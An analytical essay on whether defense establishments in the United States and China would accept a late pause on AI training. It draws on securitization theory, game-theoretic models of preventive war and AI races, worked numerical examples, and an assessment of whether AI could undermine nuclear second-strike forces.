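# National-security framing of AI and the prospects for a late pause

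## Securitization, decisive advantage and the late pause

The main question in the debate over a late AI pause is whether a defense establishment would accept a halt just when it expects to gain the most from continuing. A pause means a halt to training more capable AI systems, while a slowdown only reduces the pace. The defense establishment consists of the defense ministry, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, together with the officials and contractors who shape their advice. In the United States, it includes the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and helps protect military networks. In China, it includes the People's Liberation Army, the security ministries and the state arms makers.

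Governments are changing how they think about AI. Private companies built the leading systems and sold them as commercial products, such as chatbots and coding assistants. The same systems can find flaws in computer networks and sort intelligence, and as those uses grow, officials begin to talk about AI the way they talk about weapons. Some also seek more control. Soft nationalization is state control over access, release, security or use of AI models while the companies stay private; under full nationalization, the state owns or directly operates the developers. A halt to training, which might once have been a matter for commercial regulators, starts to look like arms control. Scholars of international relations call this wider change securitization.

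### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde gave securitization theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They asked how an issue comes to count as a security issue, whereas security analysts had mostly asked how large a threat was and what to do about it. They answered that someone presents the issue as a threat to survival, and an audience then accepts measures outside normal politics.

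The account has four parts. A speaker, usually someone with the authority to get such a claim accepted, says that something is under threat. The thing said to be under threat, called the referent object, can be a nation, a way of life or humanity as a whole. The third part is an audience, which has to agree, and the fourth is exceptional measures, which the audience would reject in ordinary times. In the wording that Buzan and Wæver adopted in 2003, which Stritzel (2007) quotes, the shared sense of threat has only to "enable a call for urgent and exceptional measures", so the government need not have used any yet.

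E-IR's textbook chapter *Securitisation Theory* illustrates the parts of the theory with France in 2015. After the Paris attacks of November 13, President François Hollande declared that "France is at war". He was the speaker, and the referent object was France as a country of liberty. He called the destruction of the Islamic State group a necessity and announced border controls and a state of emergency, which gave the security forces controversial powers at home. The chapter counts this as a success because enough of the country went along. Had the audience refused, his speech would have remained only an attempt, which the theorists call a securitizing move. The theory is about how people come to agree on a response, and it doesn't imply that the attacks were imaginary or the danger small.

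When AI is framed as a security issue, the choice of referent object (the thing said to be under threat) matters most. If an official tells a legislature that a rival's AI threatens the nation, the natural remedy is to go faster than the rival, but if the official says that advanced AI threatens everybody, whoever builds it, the natural remedy is to stop, preferably together with the rival. The second pattern is macrosecuritization, in which the thing under threat is larger than a state, usually humanity. Treating AI as a security issue therefore does not necessarily rule out restraint. It raises the stakes and loosens the ordinary rules, but whether this leads to racing or restraint depends on what people think they are protecting.

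In the United States, the government has so far used exceptional measures mostly to speed up work on AI. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", according to the department. He set up a team that can waive requirements not set by statute. This exception is fairly mild because the team must still follow laws passed by Congress, but it follows the recognizable reasoning that delay is the threat, so the rules that cause delay must give way.

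Audiences do not always accept a claim that something is a security threat. In the conceptual preprint *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) discusses American officials who describe European reliance on Chinese AI hardware as such a threat. European firms and policymakers have commercial interests in that hardware and good experiences with it, and Max considers the outcome uncertain.

Securitization theorists also disagree about how securitization happens, and the dispute bears on AI. *WMD, WMD, WMD* (Oren and Solomon, 2014) points out that the 1998 book gives two accounts: sometimes the speaker's words take effect at once, and sometimes the speaker argues and the audience gradually comes round. It also discusses critics, including the sociologist Didier Bigo, who find securitization less in speeches than in the routine work of security professionals. The critics seem to have a point about AI,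 since an organization that uses it every day hardly needs a speech to convince it that AI is a military matter. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, said in September 2026 that perhaps 80,000 people across the department had used AI before it introduced its GenAI.mil platform, and that up to 2 million a week now did. These are his own figures, and they count users without measuring how much anyone depends on the tool.

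### An ordinary lead and a decisive one

Much of the alarm about AI and war rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". He was mainly concerned with what an AI system or the project behind it might achieve. For states, the useful definition is a lead large enough for one actor to overcome all rivals, including their nuclear deterrents.

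EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that such an advantage is relative, since a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the dominant party might itself have to be safe from attack. A state that could devastate its rival but would be devastated in return does not have a decisive advantage.

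A decisive advantage, unlike an ordinary military lead, removes an opponent's ability to answer with nuclear weapons. A state with an ordinary lead may have better aircraft, intelligence or cyber tools. It can expect to win battles against weaker opponents and to make a strong opponent's plans more expensive, but a nuclear-armed opponent can still retaliate. James Fearon makes this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He contends that even a state with massive economic and conventional advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. To do so, it would need a first strike that reliably destroyed the peer's nuclear forces, or a defense that stopped whatever weapons survived.

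Fearon doubts that AI will supply either, and others disagree with him. But a defense establishment acts on what it expects, which may not be possible. In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that even if a disarming strike is technically infeasible, fear that a rival will soon be capable of one could motivate preventive action.

A pause is riskier if AI offers a decisive advantage rather than an ordinary lead. A state that stops for two years and finds that its rival cheated can spend the following years making up an ordinary lead, but it may never get the chance to catch up if the rival's advantage is decisive. A rival's promise not to exploit such an advantage would not help much, even if sincere, because nobody could enforce it once the rival had the advantage. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power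 and the incentive to break it.

### Early and late pauses

States agree to an early pause before AI promises large military gains, and to a late pause when such gains look close. Each faces an obstacle that mostly doesn't affect the other.

The evidence of danger is weaker early on. Officials hear forecasts but see few incidents, so they have little reason to give up a useful technology. *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023) reported that in this setting the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, answered calls for a six-month pause with "No". But an early pause also gives up little that a general would recognize as a weapon.

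Later, the evidence improves, but so does the temptation to defect, which means continuing, secretly or openly, with work an agreement forbids. A state gains little by defecting when the work leads to a slightly better product, but a great deal when it might settle a contest between great powers. States that comply also have less time to respond, because breakout time is shorter. Breakout time is how long a state that breaks an agreement needs to reach the advantage the agreement was meant to prevent.

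Suppose, hypothetically, that inspectors need six months to discover a secret training program. If the breakout time is five years, the honest side still has four and a half years to resume its own training or put pressure on the cheat. If the breakout time is four months, the cheat finishes two months before anybody notices. Because breakout time is shorter in a late pause, such a pause may fail even with better inspection than an early pause would need.

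Inspection may also be harder to arrange by then. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are so closely integrated, and often so similar in function, that monitors would need access to a state's military and economic secrets. Armed forces that have recently built AI into their operations have more of these secrets to protect.

One factor could favor a late pause. Defecting is worthwhile only if the defector can control what it builds. If a defense establishment came to believe that the next system would not reliably obey its operators, it would see less to gain from defecting, and perhaps nothing. At the late stage, stronger evidence that a system is dangerous to its owner can therefore lower the military value of continuing as well as alarm the public, whereas evidence that it is very dangerous to an enemy makes it more attractive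 to the military.

The state leading the race has the most to gain from continuing and the state behind has the most to fear, so the trailing state may want a freeze that the leader refuses. It may also consider attacking. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state which believes a rival is close to neutralizing its deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first".

It is also unclear when "late" begins. Sarah Kreps expects the greatest danger in the ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks), when states know little about each other's progress and can easily misjudge it. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Brundage replies, in effect, that haste makes companies and governments cut corners. Both are arguing about a situation without precedent. The ambiguity Kreps describes also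 complicates a late pause, because two governments can look at the same model and disagree about whether they are negotiating early or late.

Several events in 2026 made the question more than theoretical. On September 1 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest on its own risk scale, for the first time. The rating is the company's own judgment, and a capable hacking system is far from a decisive advantage. But it does mean that a commercial product now has capabilities that armed forces want.

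The NSA already uses a comparable system. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, relaying the New York Times in August, described the agency's experimental use of Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds weaknesses in software. Despite broader Pentagon restrictions on Anthropic's products, the agency was using it to test American military networks and to look for openings in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. In the same month, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Anthropic's Claude in Operation Epic Fury. A pause on training would leave existing models like these in service, but the military would give up their successors.

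In late September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Ten days later he said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement on military decisions does not limit the training of more capable systems.

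### The people who advise and the people who decide

Neither "Washington" nor "Beijing" is a single actor, because the leaders who sign agreements are separate from the defense establishments that advise them. On September 23, 2026, Stanley rejected a slowdown, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place, and MeriTalk noted that he had also urged Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause. Stanley's phrase describes a halt that binds only American companies, not an agreement that also binds China. Whether defense officials would oppose such an agreement is a separate question.

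Trump sided with Stanley that day, but within the week his administration had agreed to talk to China about AI. Presidents do act on AI without waiting for the Pentagon's support, but an agreement to stop training would be harder to make and keep without it.

The most obvious reason is that few politicians can judge for themselves whether giving up a future system would leave the country exposed, so they ask the people whose job it is to know. E-IR makes the related point that security professionals, such as soldiers, police and intelligence officers, compete over who has the right knowledge of a threat and the right remedy for it. In the terms of securitization theory, the defense establishment can be the speaker and the president the audience.

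Military leaders can also influence the Senate vote on a treaty, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Senators who fear looking weak can cite a general who supports the treaty, and opponents can cite one who does not. China has no equivalent of an independent Senate, and the Communist Party commands the army, so the defense establishment there would have to influence the decision mainly by advising the leadership.

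In both countries, leaders rely heavily on intelligence agencies to tell them whether the other side is cheating. If the agencies report that they could not detect a secret training program, a leader will struggle to defend the agreement at home. The NSA has a conflict of interest, because it is testing Mythos for offensive use and would probably also help judge whether China was keeping to a pause.

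Leaders often have an incentive to bargain with their own defense establishments as well as with the foreign power. Military safeguards are the conditions that armed forces attach to their support for an arms-control agreement. For an AI pause, they might include funding for better monitoring, continued work on defensive systems, or a standing ability to resume training at short notice. The ability to resume training quickly would reassure the officers who asked for it, but it would also shorten the breakout time, and the other side would probably ask for the same.

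## Models of racing and restraint near decisive advantage

War wastes lives and money, so two governments should usually be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that one reason they sometimes fail is the commitment problem, in which a state that expects its rival to grow strong enough to break a bargain may prefer to fight now.

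In Fearon's model, two states divide something they both want, such as territory, and they divide it again in every period. State A makes a demand, and state B either accepts it or goes to war. Today A would win a war with probability p₁, but from the next period its chance rises to p₂ and stays there. Once A is stronger, it will demand everything that B would rather surrender than fight over. A would like to reassure B, but the most it can do is hand over the whole prize for one period, because nobody can hold it to a promise after that. B therefore attacks immediately if

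δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

Here δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the states care about the next period compared with this one, and c_B is B's cost of fighting. B attacks if it expects to lose too much military power relative to that cost.

B can reason this way even if it understands A perfectly and doesn't expect A ever to attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept from a stronger A. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders ran a serious risk of war partly because Russian military power was growing. Russia might have liked to promise not to press too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise later, so it wasn't worth proposing.

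Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism covers preventive wars, first strikes and fights over strategic territory. Let M₁(t) be what the rising state could secure for itself by fighting at time t, M₂(t) the same for the declining state, and V the total value of what they are dividing. Bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > V − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side of Powell's condition is roughly how fast power is shifting, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. For states that care a lot about the future, the condition simplifies. The declining state attacks when Δ(1 − L) > L, where Δ is the rise in the rising state's chance of victory and L is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war would destroy 10% of the prize, a rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough, but if war would destroy half or more, no rise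 is enough.

That last result is somewhat reassuring about AI. A nuclear war would probably destroy more than half of what the United States and China are competing over, so by Powell's formula neither should start one to stop the other's AI program. This reasoning doesn't rule out less destructive preventive action, such as sabotaging a data center, although sabotage only delays a rival, whereas a war in Powell's model settles the contest for good. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's account to the approach of superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of preemptive war, mainly because of commitment problems.

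Fearon also wrote that the rising state may want to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so may prevent an attack. For this reason, a power that gained territory in classical European diplomacy sometimes let its rivals make compensating gains. A late pause would be a similar remedy, since the leader would stop adding to the strength that frightens its rival.

The trouble with a pause is that the leader could start again. Many agreements hold because a state that cheats can expect retaliation later. Fearon points out that this doesn't work for two gunslingers who each want to shoot the other in the back, because the one who trusts too much will be dead and unable to retaliate. A decisive strategic advantage would put states in a similar position.

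The political scientists Debs and Monteiro raise a serious objection to all this, according to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. If everyone can see a military investment that takes time to produce results, the rival can threaten to attack before it does. Knowing this, the first state doesn't invest, and the shift in power never happens. Preventive war therefore requires uncertainty about whether a shift is under way. For AI, this suggests that a training program is less dangerous when the other side can see it and credibly threaten to respond.

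### Trading safety for speed

Fearon's account of preventive war takes shifts in power as given. In an AI race, each side chooses how fast to go and may be able to go faster by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that choice.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A disaster gives everyone 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

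Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, that the leader is ahead by 0.3, and that enmity is 1, so losing is worth zero to either team. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by dropping its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it nearly a 20% chance of success. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.3, where overtaking is no longer worthwhile. It still wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so disaster is most likely when the lead is narrow and enmity is high.

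The surprising result concerns information. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams, worked out from the formulas in the paper.

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows. A team that has no idea where it stands gains only a slightly better chance of winning from cutting safety a little, and it makes any win more dangerous. When µ is 2, capability counts for so much that neither team cuts safety at all. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and two teams that know they are nearly level push each other to cut safety further. More information doesn't always make things worse, though. In the second row, where teams dislike each other less and capability matters less, it is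 safer for both to know everything than for each to know only its own strength, because a trailing team that minds losing less gives up sooner.

Full information has some benefit even when the teams are bitter enemies. In the top row, there is a one-in-four chance that the leader finds itself far enough ahead to take every precaution, and the danger comes from the other three-quarters of cases.

This result is compatible with Debs and Monteiro's view that visibility prevents conflict, because the two models involve different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how strong their rivals are and can respond only by racing harder, whereas Debs and Monteiro's states learn what a rival is doing and can threaten to punish it. An agreement to pause requires information about what rivals are doing, but inspectors who gather it will probably also learn something about how strong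 those rivals are, which is one source of the tension between inspection and secrecy.

Armstrong and colleagues wrote about development teams in general. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied the corresponding problem for states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). According to Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), they solved for the safety that states choose under different assumptions about what they know of national capabilities, and asked how risk depends on uncertainty and on how decisive the race is. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues cite both groups for the findings that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when rivals are nearly even, and that there is more room for restraint when the winner's advantage is smaller. Both findings make a late pause look harder to achieve,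 if "late" means that a small lead could soon become a decisive one.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, combines two older kinds of model. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, it takes the security dilemma from models of nuclear arms races, in which states weigh power against the risk of catastrophe, and uncertainty and first-mover advantages from models of patent races. Stafford and colleagues also find closely matched competitors especially dangerous. More unexpectedly, they find that investment in safety can raise the total risk, because it encourages states to deploy less mature systems sooner.

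### Races that states can stop

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can take more care, but they can't agree to stop. Several models from 2026 address stopping more directly, and their results differ mostly because they assign different values to a pause.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the bleakest model. Each state's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient, ψ. A state that pauses alone becomes less secure, so all states race and take less care than would be best for the world. But the formula leaves out the harm from a disaster, so it was always likely to favor racing. It is also more favorable to a mutual pause than the paper's conclusion suggests, because if ψ is 1 and both sides give up the same amount of capability, neither loses any security.

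Roussel and colleagues model a race in which catastrophe can be worse than losing the race. Two states each choose either to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or to pause, which carries no such risk. The 15% is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. The most important parameter is C, the cost of losing control of a superintelligence relative to the benefit of winning safely.

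The formulas give thresholds for C. Suppose two states are evenly matched, each expects the winner to take everything, and there is little technological uncertainty. If C is below about 1.6, both race. If C is above about 8.9, each would pause even while the other raced. In between, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same, and race if it doesn't. The paper calls these three situations Preemption, Safe Harmony and Trust, respectively.

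A fourth, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning and C is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The leader is willing to pause because, in this model, it still has a 90% chance of winning if both sides pause, and it would then win safely. That assumption is generous to anyone trying to persuade a leader to pause.

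In Roussel and colleagues' model, doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the C at which evenly matched states will agree to pause from about 1.6 to about 0.8. Uncertainty presumably shrinks as superintelligence gets closer, so governments would have to fear disaster more to agree to a late pause than to an early one. Roussel and colleagues think this fear is growing, and they cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the new AI safety institutes. These mostly reflect the views of researchers, the public and civilian agencies, so they are weak evidence of what defense ministries think.

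Gan looks at whether a pause can last once two states have agreed to it. He starts with a leader about six months ahead. If the leader stops, a follower that secretly continues needs 12 months rather than six to catch up, because it has less and less to copy as it gets closer. Both states gain from the pause, but each would gain more by cheating undetected. Monitoring therefore has to make cheating not worth the risk, and its burden on either state can't exceed what that state gains from the pause.

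Both states keep accumulating computing power during the pause, so the follower's breakout time shrinks even if both comply. It falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and to 5.7 after two. Monitors then have to catch cheating sooner, which makes monitoring more expensive. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the pause stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. It lasts 25.5 months if the two sides also commit to matched and verified safety research, and 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause never starts. All of these durations are well short of the five years in the published proposal Gan has in mind. A pause that capped computing power as well as training would stop the breakout time from shrinking.

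I'd be wary of the exact dates, because Gan says that no evidence guides some of the values behind them.

Gan's standard of deterrence may also be too low for a defense ministry. At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors catch a secret program in time in only about 32% of cases, which makes cheating unprofitable on average but still lets it succeed in the other 68%. By Gan's formula, keeping the chance of a successful breakout below 10% would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either state would pay for, even on the first day. On the other hand, Gan assumes that being overtaken for a while is a disaster, yet in his simulation a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheats still reaches the most advanced level of AI first.

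### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these considerations fit together. Suppose a state values winning the race at 50, losing it to the rival at −100, a disaster at −200, and mutual restraint at 0. Let p be the state's chance of winning, d the chance that the race ends in disaster, and c the chance that the rival cheats on a pause and wins.

Value of racing = (1 − d)(50p − 100(1 − p)) − 200d

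Value of a pause = −100c

The state accepts a pause when the second number is higher than the first.

| Chance of winning (p) | Chance of disaster (d) | Value of racing | Accepts a pause if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | −42.5 | 42.5% |
| 90% | 10% | +11.5 | no value of c |
| 90% | 15% | −0.25 | 0.25% |
| 90% | 20% | −12 | 12% |
| 10% | 10% | −96.5 | 96.5% |

An evenly matched state will accept a pause even if it thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will cheat and win, because racing is such a bad option. A state that is far behind will accept a pause on almost any terms.

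The leader is the harder side to persuade. When the risk of disaster, d, is 10%, it refuses even a perfectly verified pause, because racing is worth more to it than a draw. It begins to consider a pause only when d passes about 15%, and at 20% it accepts only if c is below 12%. Verification has no effect on the leader's decision below the 15% threshold but matters a great deal above it. The leader's estimate of d therefore matters as much as verification, and anyone trying to arrange a late pause may need to work on that estimate before the inspections.

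The example also produces a paradox similar to the one Stafford and colleagues found. Suppose the leader thinks the risk of disaster is 20% and the chance of being cheated is 5%, so it accepts a pause. Then its researchers find a way to halve the risk. Racing now looks better than pausing, the agreement collapses, and the world faces a 10% chance of disaster that the pause had been preventing.

The chance of cheating, c, depends partly on the design of the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) frames the choice between designs as finding the one that least increases the first defector's chance of winning. That is a good way to think about c, but it only helps with states already willing to consider a pause.

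### Testing the assumptions

The example values a draw at 0 for everyone, including a leader with a 90% chance of victory. A real leader might feel that it was giving up too much. If it valued a draw at −20, it would refuse a pause until d passed about 23%, even with perfect verification. The terms of the pause can change this threshold considerably. If the pause froze its lead in place, as in Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader might value the draw at +20 and would then consider a pause once d passed about 6%.

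A pause that locks in the leader's advantage may not be the easiest to negotiate, even though the trailing state in the example is desperate to avoid losing. After the Second World War, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Hatz reports one explanation, that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. A trailing state may also expect to catch up, or may care about fairness in ways the example ignores.

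The example also assumes everybody agrees about the risks. Suppose a leader's defense ministry puts the chance of disaster at 5% and its government scientists put it at 25%. The state should refuse any pause under the ministry's estimate, but accept one under the scientists' estimate if c is below about 24%. The rival and the inspectors are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on whose estimate the president believes.

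Disagreement about who is winning also makes a pause harder to agree on. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at about even. Fearon uses the case to show how private information can make two states too optimistic to reach a bargain. If two evenly matched states each believed they had a 70% chance of winning the AI race, with d at 10%, each would accept a pause only if c were below 15.5%, compared with 42.5% if both knew their chances were equal.

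Sharing information would help with that sort of mistake, but it might not help with estimating d, the chance of an AI disaster. Fearon notes that analysts can also reach different conclusions from the same facts when a problem is too complex, and estimating d seems to be such a problem.

Finally, a state is not a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues list this among the limits of their model, noting that politicians facing an election may prefer short-term policies to those that would be best for the country over time. Powell modeled a version of this problem for war, in which a ruling faction may choose to fight even though the country would do better to settle, because victory improves the faction's chance of staying in power. The out-of-power faction could in principle offer to compensate it for settling, but couldn't be trusted to do so after taking over.

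A defense establishment can face a choice similar to a ruling faction's. A pause might be good for the country while the armed forces lose money, programs and influence. In the example's terms, if a defense ministry counted those losses as 20, then at even odds and a 10% risk of disaster it would support a pause only if c were below 22.5%, while the country as a whole should accept anything below 42.5%. A president could promise to make up the difference with other programs, but the officers could not be sure the next president would keep that promise, so they would have a reason to demand the money before the treaty is signed.

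## Whether AI could deliver decisive military advantage

The models of an AI race assign a value to winning but leave out how a lead in AI would give one state power over a nuclear-armed rival. That rival relies on its second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote a *Foreign Affairs* essay about whether AI could eliminate that ability. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, they described three ways to try. An attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry its launch orders, or shoot down whatever it fires back. AI could also speed up weapons research, which would help with all three.

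### Finding every weapon

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Radar barely works through seawater, so navies mostly listen for them. Some submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. An AI system might detect fainter traces by combining sonar with satellite images of wakes and measurements of how a steel hull disturbs the magnetic field. Underwater drones could add more data.

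The main objection is that finding a rival's missile submarines means searching tens of millions of square miles, including waters near the rival's coast, where it can sabotage the sensors. Underwater drones have little endurance, and the rival can jam sensors or create decoys by playing recordings of a submarine underwater. Winter-Levy cites a paper by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. But between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. It was never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union, but one side clearly can become more vulnerable for a while.

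AI has a better chance against missiles that move by road. Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks, which hide under bridges and netting and in tunnels. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training an algorithm. The algorithm would only need to shrink the area that the attacker has to bombard, not find each truck exactly.

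One objection is that a state can easily hide its launchers. Lalwani mentions covering roads with netting and building dummy trucks, and Winter-Levy adds that driving launchers faster also helps. None of these measures requires AI as good as the attacker's.

An attacker also has to find every launcher. Suppose a rival has 100 launchers, and AI gives the attacker a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is then about 37%. If the chance for each launcher is 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 90%, which leaves about a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation. Missing a submarine could be worse, since Winter-Levy says one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

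The attacker couldn't be confident in figures like 99.9% anyway. Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that a disarming strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. He draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argues that combining the sensor data for such a strike may be beyond any computer. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

### Command systems, missile defense and faster research

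A cyberattack could stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. This is the route closest to current practice, because the NSA already uses Mythos to look for openings in rival networks. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command systems, and the hardest to assess.

The defender has several layers of protection. The American command system has more than 150 separate systems, and some command bunkers lie about 700 meters underground. An intruder would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time, and a defender who found the intruder might think that a nuclear attack had begun. Fearon points out that disabling communications is temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the defender recovered. Even disabling communications permanently might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders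 carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell them to retaliate if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leadership was dead.

Missile defense has to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them, all in under 30 minutes. AI could help separate real warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. But a decoy usually costs less than the interceptor it wastes, and a rival that expects observers at its missile tests can distort the tests to mislead the algorithms. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system costing around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, which might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

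Even a perfect missile defense would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, and a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's territory. As Fearon notes, Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

Faster research is the most open-ended route to a decisive advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. A paper published by OpenAI gives a hypothetical example in which, by 2030, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace. The US Navy would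 not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, but undersea sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level expected when that submarine retired.

The example assumes that better ways of hiding submarines don't arrive just as quickly. Fearon also doubts that research can remove every obstacle. If a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, no amount of intelligence will predict the choice. If the oceans did become transparent, he adds, a state could move its missile submarines to inland waters such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't follow.

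These objections consider each route separately. Pimpale warns about a large lead in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) and explains in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* how improvements could support each other. Better detection would find more targets, more accurate missiles would kill fewer civilians and make a strike easier to justify politically, and better defenses would let the attacker tolerate an imperfect strike. If a rival has 300 warheads, a strike that destroys 95% of them leaves 15, and a defense that stops two-thirds of those lets five through.

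Whether five is few enough is a political question. Most academic theorists of deterrence think an attack that lets even a few warheads through has failed, but US government policy has long favored damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. This matters for a late pause because American planners may see military value in AI gains that Fearon would consider useless.

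### How much a few months' lead is worth

Armed forces take years to absorb new technology. Fearon gives the example of an AI system that works out how to make drone swarms extremely effective. People would still have to build factories, settle disputes between parts of the military, train units and write doctrine. In the same collection, Mueller assumes that armed forces and governments will need more than a few years after artificial general intelligence arrives to integrate it widely.

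If two states each need three years to turn a new model into working weapons, and one gets the model six months earlier, it has those weapons to itself for six months. It would have to use them in that time. The United States was the only nuclear power for several years after 1945 and never attacked the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the bomb. According to Winter-Levy, this was partly because American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate an attack.

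The counter-argument is that AI may speed up AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of copies of an AI researcher design their successors, and they suggest that even a tenfold speedup would compress a decade of AI development into a year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old pace. Winter-Levy therefore compares how quickly one state gains an advantage with how quickly its rivals adapt. Rivals may also fail to notice that they need to adapt, because they would see a network of new sensors or interceptors but not better software for analyzing intelligence that the other side already collects.

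The delay is useful for a pause because a state that cheats by secretly training a better model still has to turn it into weapons before it can overcome anyone. Breakout therefore takes longer than training, which might give inspectors an extra year or two. They would get much less if the model were useful mainly for hacking or intelligence analysis, because an agency can put software to work far sooner than a navy can build submarines.

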